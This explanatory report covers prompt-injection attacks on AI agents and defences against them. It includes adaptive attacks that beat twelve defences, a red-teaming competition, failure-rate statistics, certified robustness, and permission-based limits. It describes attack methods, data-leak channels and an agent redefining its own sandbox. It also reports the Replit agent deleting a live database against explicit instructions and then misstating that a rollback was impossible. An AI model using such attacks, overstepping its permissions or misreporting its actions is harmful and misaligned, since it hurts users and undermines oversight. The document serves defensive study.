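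The other four defences faced different tests. The reinforcement-learning attack had a 100 per cent success rate against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98 per cent against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, it had to make the model carry out a task other than the one assigned without triggering the detector. The model performed the attacker's task with more than 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

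Nasr and colleagues found few new tricks among the successful attack texts. Many presented the malicious action as a routine step that the agent had to complete before it could serve the user. StruQ usually failed by accepting text that imitated a system message. Such texts are hard to filter because they contain nothing obviously hostile, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block much ordinary mail. The researchers still see some value in filters for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

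The results for MELON show most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing how the defence works. On Llama, the search reached a 76 per cent success rate without this knowledge. When given the paper and the implementation, it reached 95 per cent by finding texts that triggered the malicious tool call during the user's real task but not during the summary.

PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, with a success rate for attackers of 71 per cent or lower on every base model, but it blocked a lot of legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence and 39 per cent with PIGuard. The researchers doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

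GPT-5 Mini also resisted better than the other models, with or without a defence. The researchers believe a larger budget would break it too, but they did not test this. Its static rates were all zero, so a reviewer who saw only those results would rank the undefended model level with every defended version, although the adaptive rates range from 47 to 81 per cent.

### What the human attackers added

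More than 500 people entered the competition, which had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but did not know which defence, if any, was present. The shortest successful text won each challenge, so contestants had a reason to keep refining attacks that already worked.

According to the paper, contestants beat every challenge. Both people and the search attack attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the humans, since it compares the combined successes of a large crowd with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

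The rates per submission look very different. For GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter, 0.0 per cent of submissions succeeded at either of two settings. Rounding may hide a few successes, and the competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's own task, a condition that the automated attacks did not have to meet. Contestants sometimes did better against a defended model than an undefended one. Their success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 28.8 per cent without Spotlighting and 43.7 per cent with it. The paper warns that contestants varied greatly in skill and effort, so this difference is poor evidence that Spotlighting does harm.

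### How far the findings reach

These numbers can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could. A 98 per cent on jailbreaks and a 96 per cent on AgentDojo therefore measure different things. They also studied the defences mainly in isolation. The exceptions, which combined other defences with Meta-SecAlign, give little support to the idea that two weak defences make a strong one. Adding PIGuard to Meta-SecAlign lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks to 64 per cent, but the rate was 61 per cent with PIGuard on plain Llama.

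The generous attack budget is a more serious limitation for anyone judging a particular product. A stranger who files a bug report will not normally see a filter's confidence score, and 800 attempts might attract attention. But if the product is on sale or the model's weights are public, an attacker can rehearse in private and then file one report. The computation an attack needs can be a real defence when it is large enough, as it is in cryptography, but the researchers argue that a day's work for a cluster of ordinary processors is far too little.

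Nasr and colleagues also left out systems such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text. The attack was bound to fail against such systems in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks. Their results are evidence about defenses based on prompts, training and classifiers, and do not show that limits enforced outside the model fail in the same way.

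They argue that the most any evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A single working attack disproves the claim that no attack works. A failed attack rules out only itself, but it is still some evidence that the defence works, and stronger evidence when the attackers were skilled, knew the design and had time. A report of such a test is therefore hard to interpret unless it describes the attackers.

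The same argument applies to adaptive attacks once they become standard. The researchers ask defenders not to treat their attacks as a target, since a defence tuned to beat this particular search would have the same weakness as one tuned to a fixed list. Work on image classifiers suggests that adaptive attacks are better used in training. Training against attacks made those classifiers meaningfully robust only when the trainers generated new attacks against the current model during training, and then only against the kind of attack they had generated.

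### What developers reported in 2026

Some system cards, which developers publish to describe how they tested each major model, now report prompt injection success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat reports such results from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment with no extra safeguards, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent, and Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced it only to 57.1 per cent. The weights were the same in every test, so one success rate is not enough to describe the model's resistance.

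Later figures come from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, called IPI, run by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives the share of attacks that succeed within a set number of attempts:

| Model | Developer | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | 2.6% |
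| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | – | 20.8% |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by almost two-thirds on the same benchmark, which is good evidence of progress against that kind of attack. OpenAI's rate hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Older results are not comparable because the test changed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for that model of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after a hundred, but on a different Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks.

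Fifteen attempts is also a short test by the standards of *The Attacker Moves Second*. Against Meta-SecAlign alone, half of the search's successes took 37 queries or more. Stopping at 15 would have given a success rate below 50 per cent instead of 96. The 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 may well reflect a much stronger model, but it does not measure how that model would fare against 800 queries from an attacker that learns from each reply.

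The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's system card, which reports that attackers succeeded in none of 129 scenarios in browser tests of Opus 5. The article contrasts this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini either, but the search succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Whether the browser result is stronger evidence of resistance depends on how hard the attackers searched.

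Outsiders have had some part in these tests, but not an independent one, and the browser figure relies on Anthropic's own reporting. *Gray Swan*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the card for Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, describes the firm Gray Swan as Anthropic's external research partner. The firm's Shade tool runs adaptive attacks on coding agents with up to 200 attempts, and the firm maintains another benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan and Anthropic found grading errors in that benchmark and corrected them together before publication. The corrections may have been right, since Nasr and colleagues also caught automatic graders making mistakes, but the final rate doesn't show how much the corrections changed it.

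Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a broader arrangement, a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. The author list includes staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and US and British government institutes. This brings rival developers into one test, though several contributors work for companies whose models are the kind under attack.

Newer models have already superseded those in the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection evaluation it includes. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the release of two more models on 9 November.

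## What numbers can promise about a probabilistic component

No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate could be zero, but it could also be 1 per cent, because at that rate 129 independent attempts would all fail 27 per cent of the time.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose each hostile bug report has the same probability p of making the maintenance agent misbehave, and one report's success has no bearing on the next. The probability that n reports all fail is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty event:

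```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n
```

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

The 95 per cent confidence level means that if many teams calculated bounds this way, at most 5 per cent of them would get a bound below the true rate. A team that wants 99 per cent confidence from the same 300 attempts gets a higher bound of 1.5 per cent. When some attacks succeed, the bound lies above the measured rate. In the earlier example, where the agent behaved correctly on 990 of 1,000 hostile reports, the measured failure rate is 1 per cent and the upper bound is about 1.7 per cent.

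Measuring a small failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers a failure rate of one in 100,000. A tester needs about 10 million runs to estimate that rate with a standard error of one in a million.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

An attacker who can try k times needs only one success. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one is:

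```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each attack attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 10 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 300.

The last figure applies the 300-attempt bound to an attacker. A team that has run 300 clean attempts can claim that p is below about 1 per cent, but if p is 1 per cent, an attacker who also has 300 attempts would almost certainly get through. To keep the attacker's overall chance below 5 per cent, the team needs nearly 60 clean attempts for every attempt the attacker can make.

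People often replace the formula with simple multiplication, which works only while k × p is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this in a footnote about a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. Multiplying gives the expected number of harmful outputs, which is one a day, but the probability of at least one on a given day is about 63 per cent, because some days have none and others have several.

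The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time in each of 100 scenarios, or that they always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded at least once in about 63 scenarios in the first case and in one scenario in the second.

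Real results fall between these extremes. Claude Opus 4.5's published attack success rate of 4.7 per cent for one attempt would imply 99 per cent after a hundred if attempts were independent, but the reported figure was 63 per cent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends testing attacks over multiple attempts. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeating the attacks in CAISI's experiments raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. Two independent attempts at 57 per cent would have given 82 per cent. The single-attempt rate therefore cannot replace a measurement at the number of attempts that matters.

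### Four assumptions, and what an attacker does to them

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent, the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the product will face, the model stays the same, and the scoring is correct.

Test attempts may not be independent even before an attacker is involved. If a team writes 30 hostile bug reports and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 attempts but perhaps only 30 distinct ideas. The upper bound is 1 per cent for 300 independent clean trials and 9.5 per cent for 30, so the appropriate bound here is somewhere between the two.

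Failures also cluster on particular inputs. Kim and colleagues gave models school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. In one problem about juggling, 82 per cent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction was 2/7. A test set without that value would have made the model look several times more reliable.

An attacker most directly violates the assumption about the distribution, by looking for inputs unlike those in the test. Running more attempts from the fixed benchmark would make Meta-SecAlign's static rate of 1.9 per cent more precise, but would not bring it closer to the 96 per cent found by adaptive search. An attacker who learns from the agent's replies also violates the assumption of independence, because later attempts become more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

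The other two assumptions depend mainly on the defenders. If the provider updates the model, 300 clean attempts before the update and 300 after it cannot be combined into one test of 600. Scoring errors also matter, whether they are missed attacks or false alarms. If an automatic grader detects only 80 per cent of successful attacks, the bound on the true rate after 300 attempts with no recorded success is 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If the grader also wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, a test of 3 million attempts will produce about 3,000 false alarms, which someone has to check before the team can claim a rate of one in a million.

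### Per attempt, per task, per user, per month

A rate means little until the reader knows what the testers counted. Suppose one hostile item in 10,000 succeeds, and the product is under heavy attack. Each task reads 20 hostile items, each user runs 50 tasks a month, and there are 1,000 users. With independent attempts, the same model has all of these failure rates:

| Unit | Hostile items | Chance of at least one success |
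|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 0.01% |
| One task | 20 | 0.2% |
| One user for a month | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| All users for a month | 1,000,000 | Near certainty, with about 100 successes expected |

The denominator can also make a rate look better than it is. If only one bug report in 1,000 is hostile, the failure rate per report of any kind is one in 10 million. That number is useful for predicting how many incidents will occur at the present level of attack, but it falls whenever harmless traffic grows, even though the attacker's chances have not changed.

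*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability over the next n tasks, drawn from a stated mix of tasks called the operational profile. The result depends on the chosen definition of failure and scoring process, so it is not an intrinsic property of the model.

### Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day, yet a tester would need about a million samples to expect to see it once. Several research groups have looked for ways to estimate such rates with less computation. Their experiments concern harmful answers and other misbehaviour, not prompt injection,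 but the statistical problem is the same.

One approach is to extrapolate from the worst cases in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses once might still have an elicitation probability of 0.001. The paper converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line forecasts the highest scores in a larger set of queries.

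Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 per cent have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1 per cent have at least 0.001. This tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −log p by 0.75, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the pattern continues, −log p falls to 5.18 for the top 1 in 10,000 queries and 3.89 for the top 1 in 100,000. The worst query among 100,000 would therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.02, twenty times the highest value the test could measure.

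Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and were too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests some misses were very large. A simpler method based on a log-normal distribution underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time.

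To keep costs down, the study mostly forecast the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although many others would have been just as harmful. More importantly for security, it assumed that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries and that adversaries do not adapt. It left changes in the distribution to later work.

Importance sampling measures rare outputs directly by making them common and then correcting for it. Angell and colleagues add a vector to a model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it:

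```
estimate = average of [ h(x) × p_original(x) / p_unsafe(x) ]
```

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge model classifies response x as harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version writes a harmful response with probability 0.1 and the original would write it with probability 0.00001, that response counts as 0.0001 of a failure. The estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, so most customers of a hosted model cannot use it. The judge's mistakes can also cause errors in the estimates.

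The same study shows that testing a model once per request can miss most of the requests it will sometimes answer harmfully. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests, none of them disguised or combined with a jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent.

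Rewording mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more likely to produce a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28 per cent with the worst paraphrase. Direct sampling supported the high estimates for the worst paraphrases, but the 10,000 samples used were too few to confirm a rate as low as one in 8 million, so that figure is uncertain. A precise rate for one wording may therefore be almost useless for predicting the rate for another.

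Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event without building an unsafe model. Their method pauses the original model while it is writing many responses, copies the partial responses that seem to be heading towards the event, and drops some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original probability, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many runs. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000, and the best version of the method gave an average estimate of 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs.

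That agreement is less impressive than it looks. Individual runs varied by about 2 in 100,000, more than the quantity they were estimating, and the method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The reference value came from about a million direct samples, which implies only 13 toxic stories, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events in models that testers can reach only through an interface. The method breaks a rare event into steps. It finds the prompts that produce the longest answers, generates similar prompts, selects those with the longest answers again, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Three steps that each keep one prompt in ten reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. Eshra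 and colleagues applied the method to ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations. The probability depends on the set of possible prompts, which is defined by another language model's vocabulary, so a different choice of vocabulary gives a different result. Eshra and colleagues state that their results are controlled comparisons and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

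At still lower probabilities, the choice of estimator can determine whether a product looks safe. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small transformers. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, so a zero from such a method may only mean that the search failed. Another method tended to overestimate. The paper's own method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but the overestimating method did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

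*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. To make the forecasts, the researchers took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, replaced its last reply with one from the new model, and counted the cases of misbehaviour. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the later rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour the researchers call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

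For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although it did better on most behaviours whose rates changed substantially. The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003 per cent, which is also the 3/n bound for 100,000 clean conversations. Its sample came from ordinary users, most of whom are not attackers, so such a forecast can predict how often a product will misbehave in normal use but does not bound what a determined attacker can achieve.

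### Randomised smoothing, a guarantee for small changes

A few model-level methods do produce guarantees, for precisely defined changes to an input. The best known is randomised smoothing for image classifiers, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight bound. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change if the attacker's total change to the image is smaller than:

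```
R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )
```

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

```
R = 0.25 × ( 1.28 − (−1.28) ) = 0.64
```

The size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a change of size 0.64 could apply all of it to a single value. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a typical test image, the same change would alter each by less than 0.002, which nobody would notice. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of ImageNet images against changes smaller than 0.5.

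The defender has to estimate pA and pB by sampling, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, then pA is at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the same calculation as for 300 clean bug reports. Here, though, the calculation's assumptions hold, because the defender generates the noise independently from a known distribution and the attacker cannot influence it. The theorem then turns a measurement at one image into a statement about every image within distance R.

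Certification guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a certified answer can still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same certification procedure to measure the strength of attacks by finding altered images whose whole neighbourhood receives the wrong label.

### Certificates for text

Certificates for text define the permitted changes by counting characters or tokens, because text has no natural equivalent of a slightly different pixel. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a complete rewrite may preserve it.

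*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduces erase-and-check, a procedure that uses a safety filter to label prompts harmful or safe. In the simplest case, the attacker adds up to d tokens of any kind to the end of a harmful prompt, hoping to confuse the filter. The procedure checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

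If the attacker added d tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original harmful prompt. So if the filter recognises a harmful prompt without an added ending, the procedure is guaranteed to reject that prompt with any ending of up to d tokens, including endings no one has thought of. The procedure does not make the filter better at recognising harmful prompts.

The paper names running time as the main limitation. For a 100-token prompt and a d of 20, the procedure needs 21 checks to cover added endings. Covering one block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere takes about 1,800 checks. If the 20 tokens could be scattered through the prompt, the number of checks exceeds 10^20. Extra checks also cause more false alarms. If the filter wrongly rejects 1 per cent of safe texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks will reject 19 per cent of safe prompts. In practice, errors on overlapping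 versions will be less independent, but the paper finds that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the erase length grows.

Rewording defeats the certificate because the new text no longer contains the original prompt. If a filter recognises "explain how to build a bomb" and the attacker asks for "the assembly steps of an explosive device", erasing parts of the second text cannot produce the first. The guarantee may also not apply to prompt injection, since a bug report that tells the agent to post a configuration file in a public comment may contain nothing that a filter for harmful requests would recognise.

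SmoothLLM applies the voting idea from image classifiers to prompts. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority outcome. If a changed copy has an 80 per cent chance of defeating the attack, most of 11 independent copies will defeat it 98.8 per cent of the time. The proof, restated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes the attack text is k-unstable, meaning it stops working once at least k of its characters change. This is plausible for a meaningless string found by an optimiser, but less so for an attack written in ordinary sentences, which usually remain understandable after a few typing errors.

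*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this all-or-nothing assumption with a probabilistic one, in which an attack may survive the changes with a small probability ε. This describes real attacks better, but it makes the certificate's bound depend on measurements of how attacks tend to behave. Although the calculation is valid, its assumption fails if the next attack is less fragile than those measured.

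Another recent certificate concerns attacks on training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) starts from a voting method in which the defender trains many classifiers on separate parts of the data. If the winning answer leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes, an attacker who changes k training examples cannot alter the result. With 35 votes against 10, the lead is 25, so the result holds against changes to as many as 12 examples.

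Certificates against training-data tampering are difficult to extend to generated text because each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are fixed, so it becomes invalid if the attacker changes any of them. Simple stability is also too strict a standard for text, since it treats every change in wording as harmful. Even a successful certificate would not cover a hostile bug report at run time, because its threat model includes only tampering with the training data.

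### Multiplying the failure rates of two defences

Developers often combine defences and multiply their failure rates. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of attacks and the model follows 5 per cent. If the failures are independent, an attack gets past both with a probability of 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent. The general formula is:

```
P(both fail) = P(detector misses) × P(model follows, given that the detector missed)
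```

Out of 1,000 attacks, the detector misses 100 and the model would follow 50. If the failures are unrelated, about 5 attacks get past both. If every attack that fools the model also fools the detector, all 50 get past both, and the joint failure rate is 5 per cent, the same as it would be without the detector. If the detector catches all 50, the joint rate is zero. The individual rates are the same in all three cases, so the joint rate can't be worked out from them alone.

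The detector and the model are likely to miss some of the same attacks. Developers may train both on the same public examples, so an unfamiliar style can get past both. An attacker who knows about both defences will also search for text that defeats them together.

Kim and colleagues tested a model that answers each question several times and takes a majority vote. If a single answer is wrong 1 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three answers is wrong only 0.03 per cent of the time. In their experiments, voting removed the random errors but left the systematic ones, because the model kept making the same mistake on the same inputs. This shows how errors can fail to be independent, but not how far they do so in a typical product, because a detector and a model are less alike than copies of one model are.

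The remedy is to run the attacks through the complete system and count how many get past every layer. If 5 out of 1,000 succeed, the measured joint rate is 0.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent for attacks of that kind. Even at a true rate of 0.5 per cent per independent attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and at a rate of 5 per cent the chance is over 99 per cent.

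## Limiting what the model can reach

An attacker with 100 independent attempts and a 1 per cent chance each time will probably succeed at least once. The number of attempts stops mattering if the product has no way to do what the attacker wants. If the maintenance agent has no password for the payroll database and no network connection to it, no bug report can make the agent read the payroll.

This is the simplest system-level guarantee, and its proof makes no assumptions about the model. Let T be the set of tool calls that the surrounding software can carry out. Whatever the model outputs:

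```
effects of any run ⊆ effects of all possible sequences of calls in T
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". To show that a property P holds for every input, a reviewer checks that no sequence of calls in T can violate it. The possible bug reports are endless, but T may contain only five functions. The reviewer must consider sequences because two calls that are harmless alone can do damage together, for instance when one reads a secret file and the other posts a public comment.

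The security principle of least privilege is to give each component only the access its job requires. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* extends this by advising developers to grant an agent a privilege only when needed and remove it after each use.

### What each limit guarantees

Suppose a company's assistant answers employees' questions from a store of personnel files. A developer could give the model every file that matches a question and tell it, in the system prompt, to reveal only what the employee may see. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* warns that such an agent will reveal more as soon as someone talks it into doing so. The article reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, who move the check into the retrieval step. The software limits the database query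 to the employee's own permissions, so the model sees only the permitted results:

```
SELECT text FROM files
WHERE topic = 'parental leave'
  AND id IN (SELECT file_id FROM permissions
             WHERE user_id = :current_user)
```

The permission check ensures that the model retrieves only files the user could have opened without its help, so no wording of a question can extract a colleague's private file from the store. This depends on correct permission records, and on the software taking `current_user` from the login session and never from the model's output. The check does not protect the user's own files from an outsider whose text the model reads, because those files pass it.

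A credential is a password, key or token that a service checks before it acts. If an agent has its own credential and cannot use its user's, no tool call can do more at that service than the agent's credential allows. With a read-only token for a code repository, the maintenance agent cannot write to it, whatever the model outputs. But an attacker who controls the model can still use all the access the token gives. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

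Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach. These guarantee that the company can restore whatever the last backup contains, even if the agent deletes live data.

Coding agents need to run programs, and a program on an ordinary computer can often read the owner's files and saved keys. Isolated execution puts the program in a container, which restricts its view of the machine, or in a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer. The program can then read and change only what the developers placed inside or connected to it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger recommends isolating unattended coding agents, restricting their network traffic, and keeping cloud credentials and SSH keys (which log in to other machines) out of their environment. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection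 since 2022, agrees that this kind of isolation is the only safe way to run agents that might attract an attacker.

Isolation relies on enforcement software that has no exploitable faults and whose settings the agent cannot edit. The second condition can fail. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel told a conference about attacks in which an agent's own output redefined the boundaries of its sandbox.

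Developers can also allow network connections only to listed destinations, which prevents data from being sent directly anywhere else. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex has such a list and also lets users restrict the kinds of web request it makes. If the list includes a public code-hosting site where the agent can post, an attacker can still read stolen data posted there. The block also has to cover every kind of traffic, including address lookups like the one that carried secrets out of Claude Code.

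### The image-link leak

Microsoft describes a leak that worked without any click by the user. It needed three things:

1. The attacker's text reached the model, for example in an email.
2. The model could read the user's data, and it wrote an answer containing an image whose web address pointed to the attacker's server and included some of that data.
3. The user's browser requested the image in order to display it, which delivered the address, and the data, to the attacker.

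After Rehberger reported such a vulnerability, Microsoft deterministically blocked the leak technique. The block worked even if a detector missed the injection and the model followed it. Microsoft also looked for variants and blocked other techniques, such as generating certain untrusted links.

The property covers only this channel. A clickable link can carry the same data if the product displays it and the user clicks. An agent that can write to a public code repository can publish the data there. Microsoft also describes covert channels, in which an attacker learns something by observing whether the agent called a tool. Each observation reveals one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Twenty bits are enough to transmit a six-digit login code, which has a million possible values.

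Even with every leak blocked, the agent could still do other harm, such as writing a dishonest summary or sending the user's colleagues a phishing link in the user's name.

### The same rule as an instruction and as a permission

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform on which an AI agent builds and runs apps. He had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to live systems. According to Fortune (2025), which relied largely on Lemkin's posts, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite the freeze and explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand.

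On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by NDTV that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. He wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and announced an automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". The agent's output had described the deletion as a panicked response to empty query results, but that is poor evidence of the cause because its statement about the rollback was wrong.

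The rule "do not change the production database" was in the agent's instructions, so compliance depended on the model's learned behaviour. When the model issued a destructive command, without any attack on the system, the software carried it out. If the agent's connection had lacked permission to change the database, the same command would have failed. Permissions protect against both mistakes and attacks because they do not depend on why the model issued the command.

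According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent works on a development database and reads live data through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. This prevents the agent from changing the live data directly, but the agent can still read it.

The agent can also still change the production database indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure to the production database, including deleted tables and columns. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. A careless approval can still destroy data. For example, if the agent renames a column and the user does not confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the column's contents.

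The restriction also applies only to the production database that Replit manages. Some apps use another database, whose connection details the user has stored in the project, and separating Replit's own two databases does not protect it. The separation therefore ensures that the agent cannot modify the production database Replit manages, but not that it cannot damage the app's live data.

### Dropping to the privileges of the least trusted author

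David C recommends a design rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If the text in the model's context comes from n people, the model keeps only the privileges they all share:

```
model's privileges = privileges of person 1 ∩ ... ∩ privileges of person n
```

The maintainer of the software project may read private configuration files, write code and post comments. A stranger may read public files and post comments. Once the agent has read the stranger's bug report, it too may only read public files and post comments. Even a perfect injection should then let the stranger do nothing they could not already do from their own account, so the agent is no longer useful to them as a confused deputy.

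Restricting an agent to a stranger's privileges when it opens a stranger's bug report may not protect private data it has already read. Suppose the agent reads a private configuration file and then the bug report. The file's contents are still in its context, and strangers are allowed to post comments, so an injected instruction could make the agent publish the file. The software therefore has to restrict what is already in the context as well as what the agent does next, for example by starting with an empty context before opening the report.

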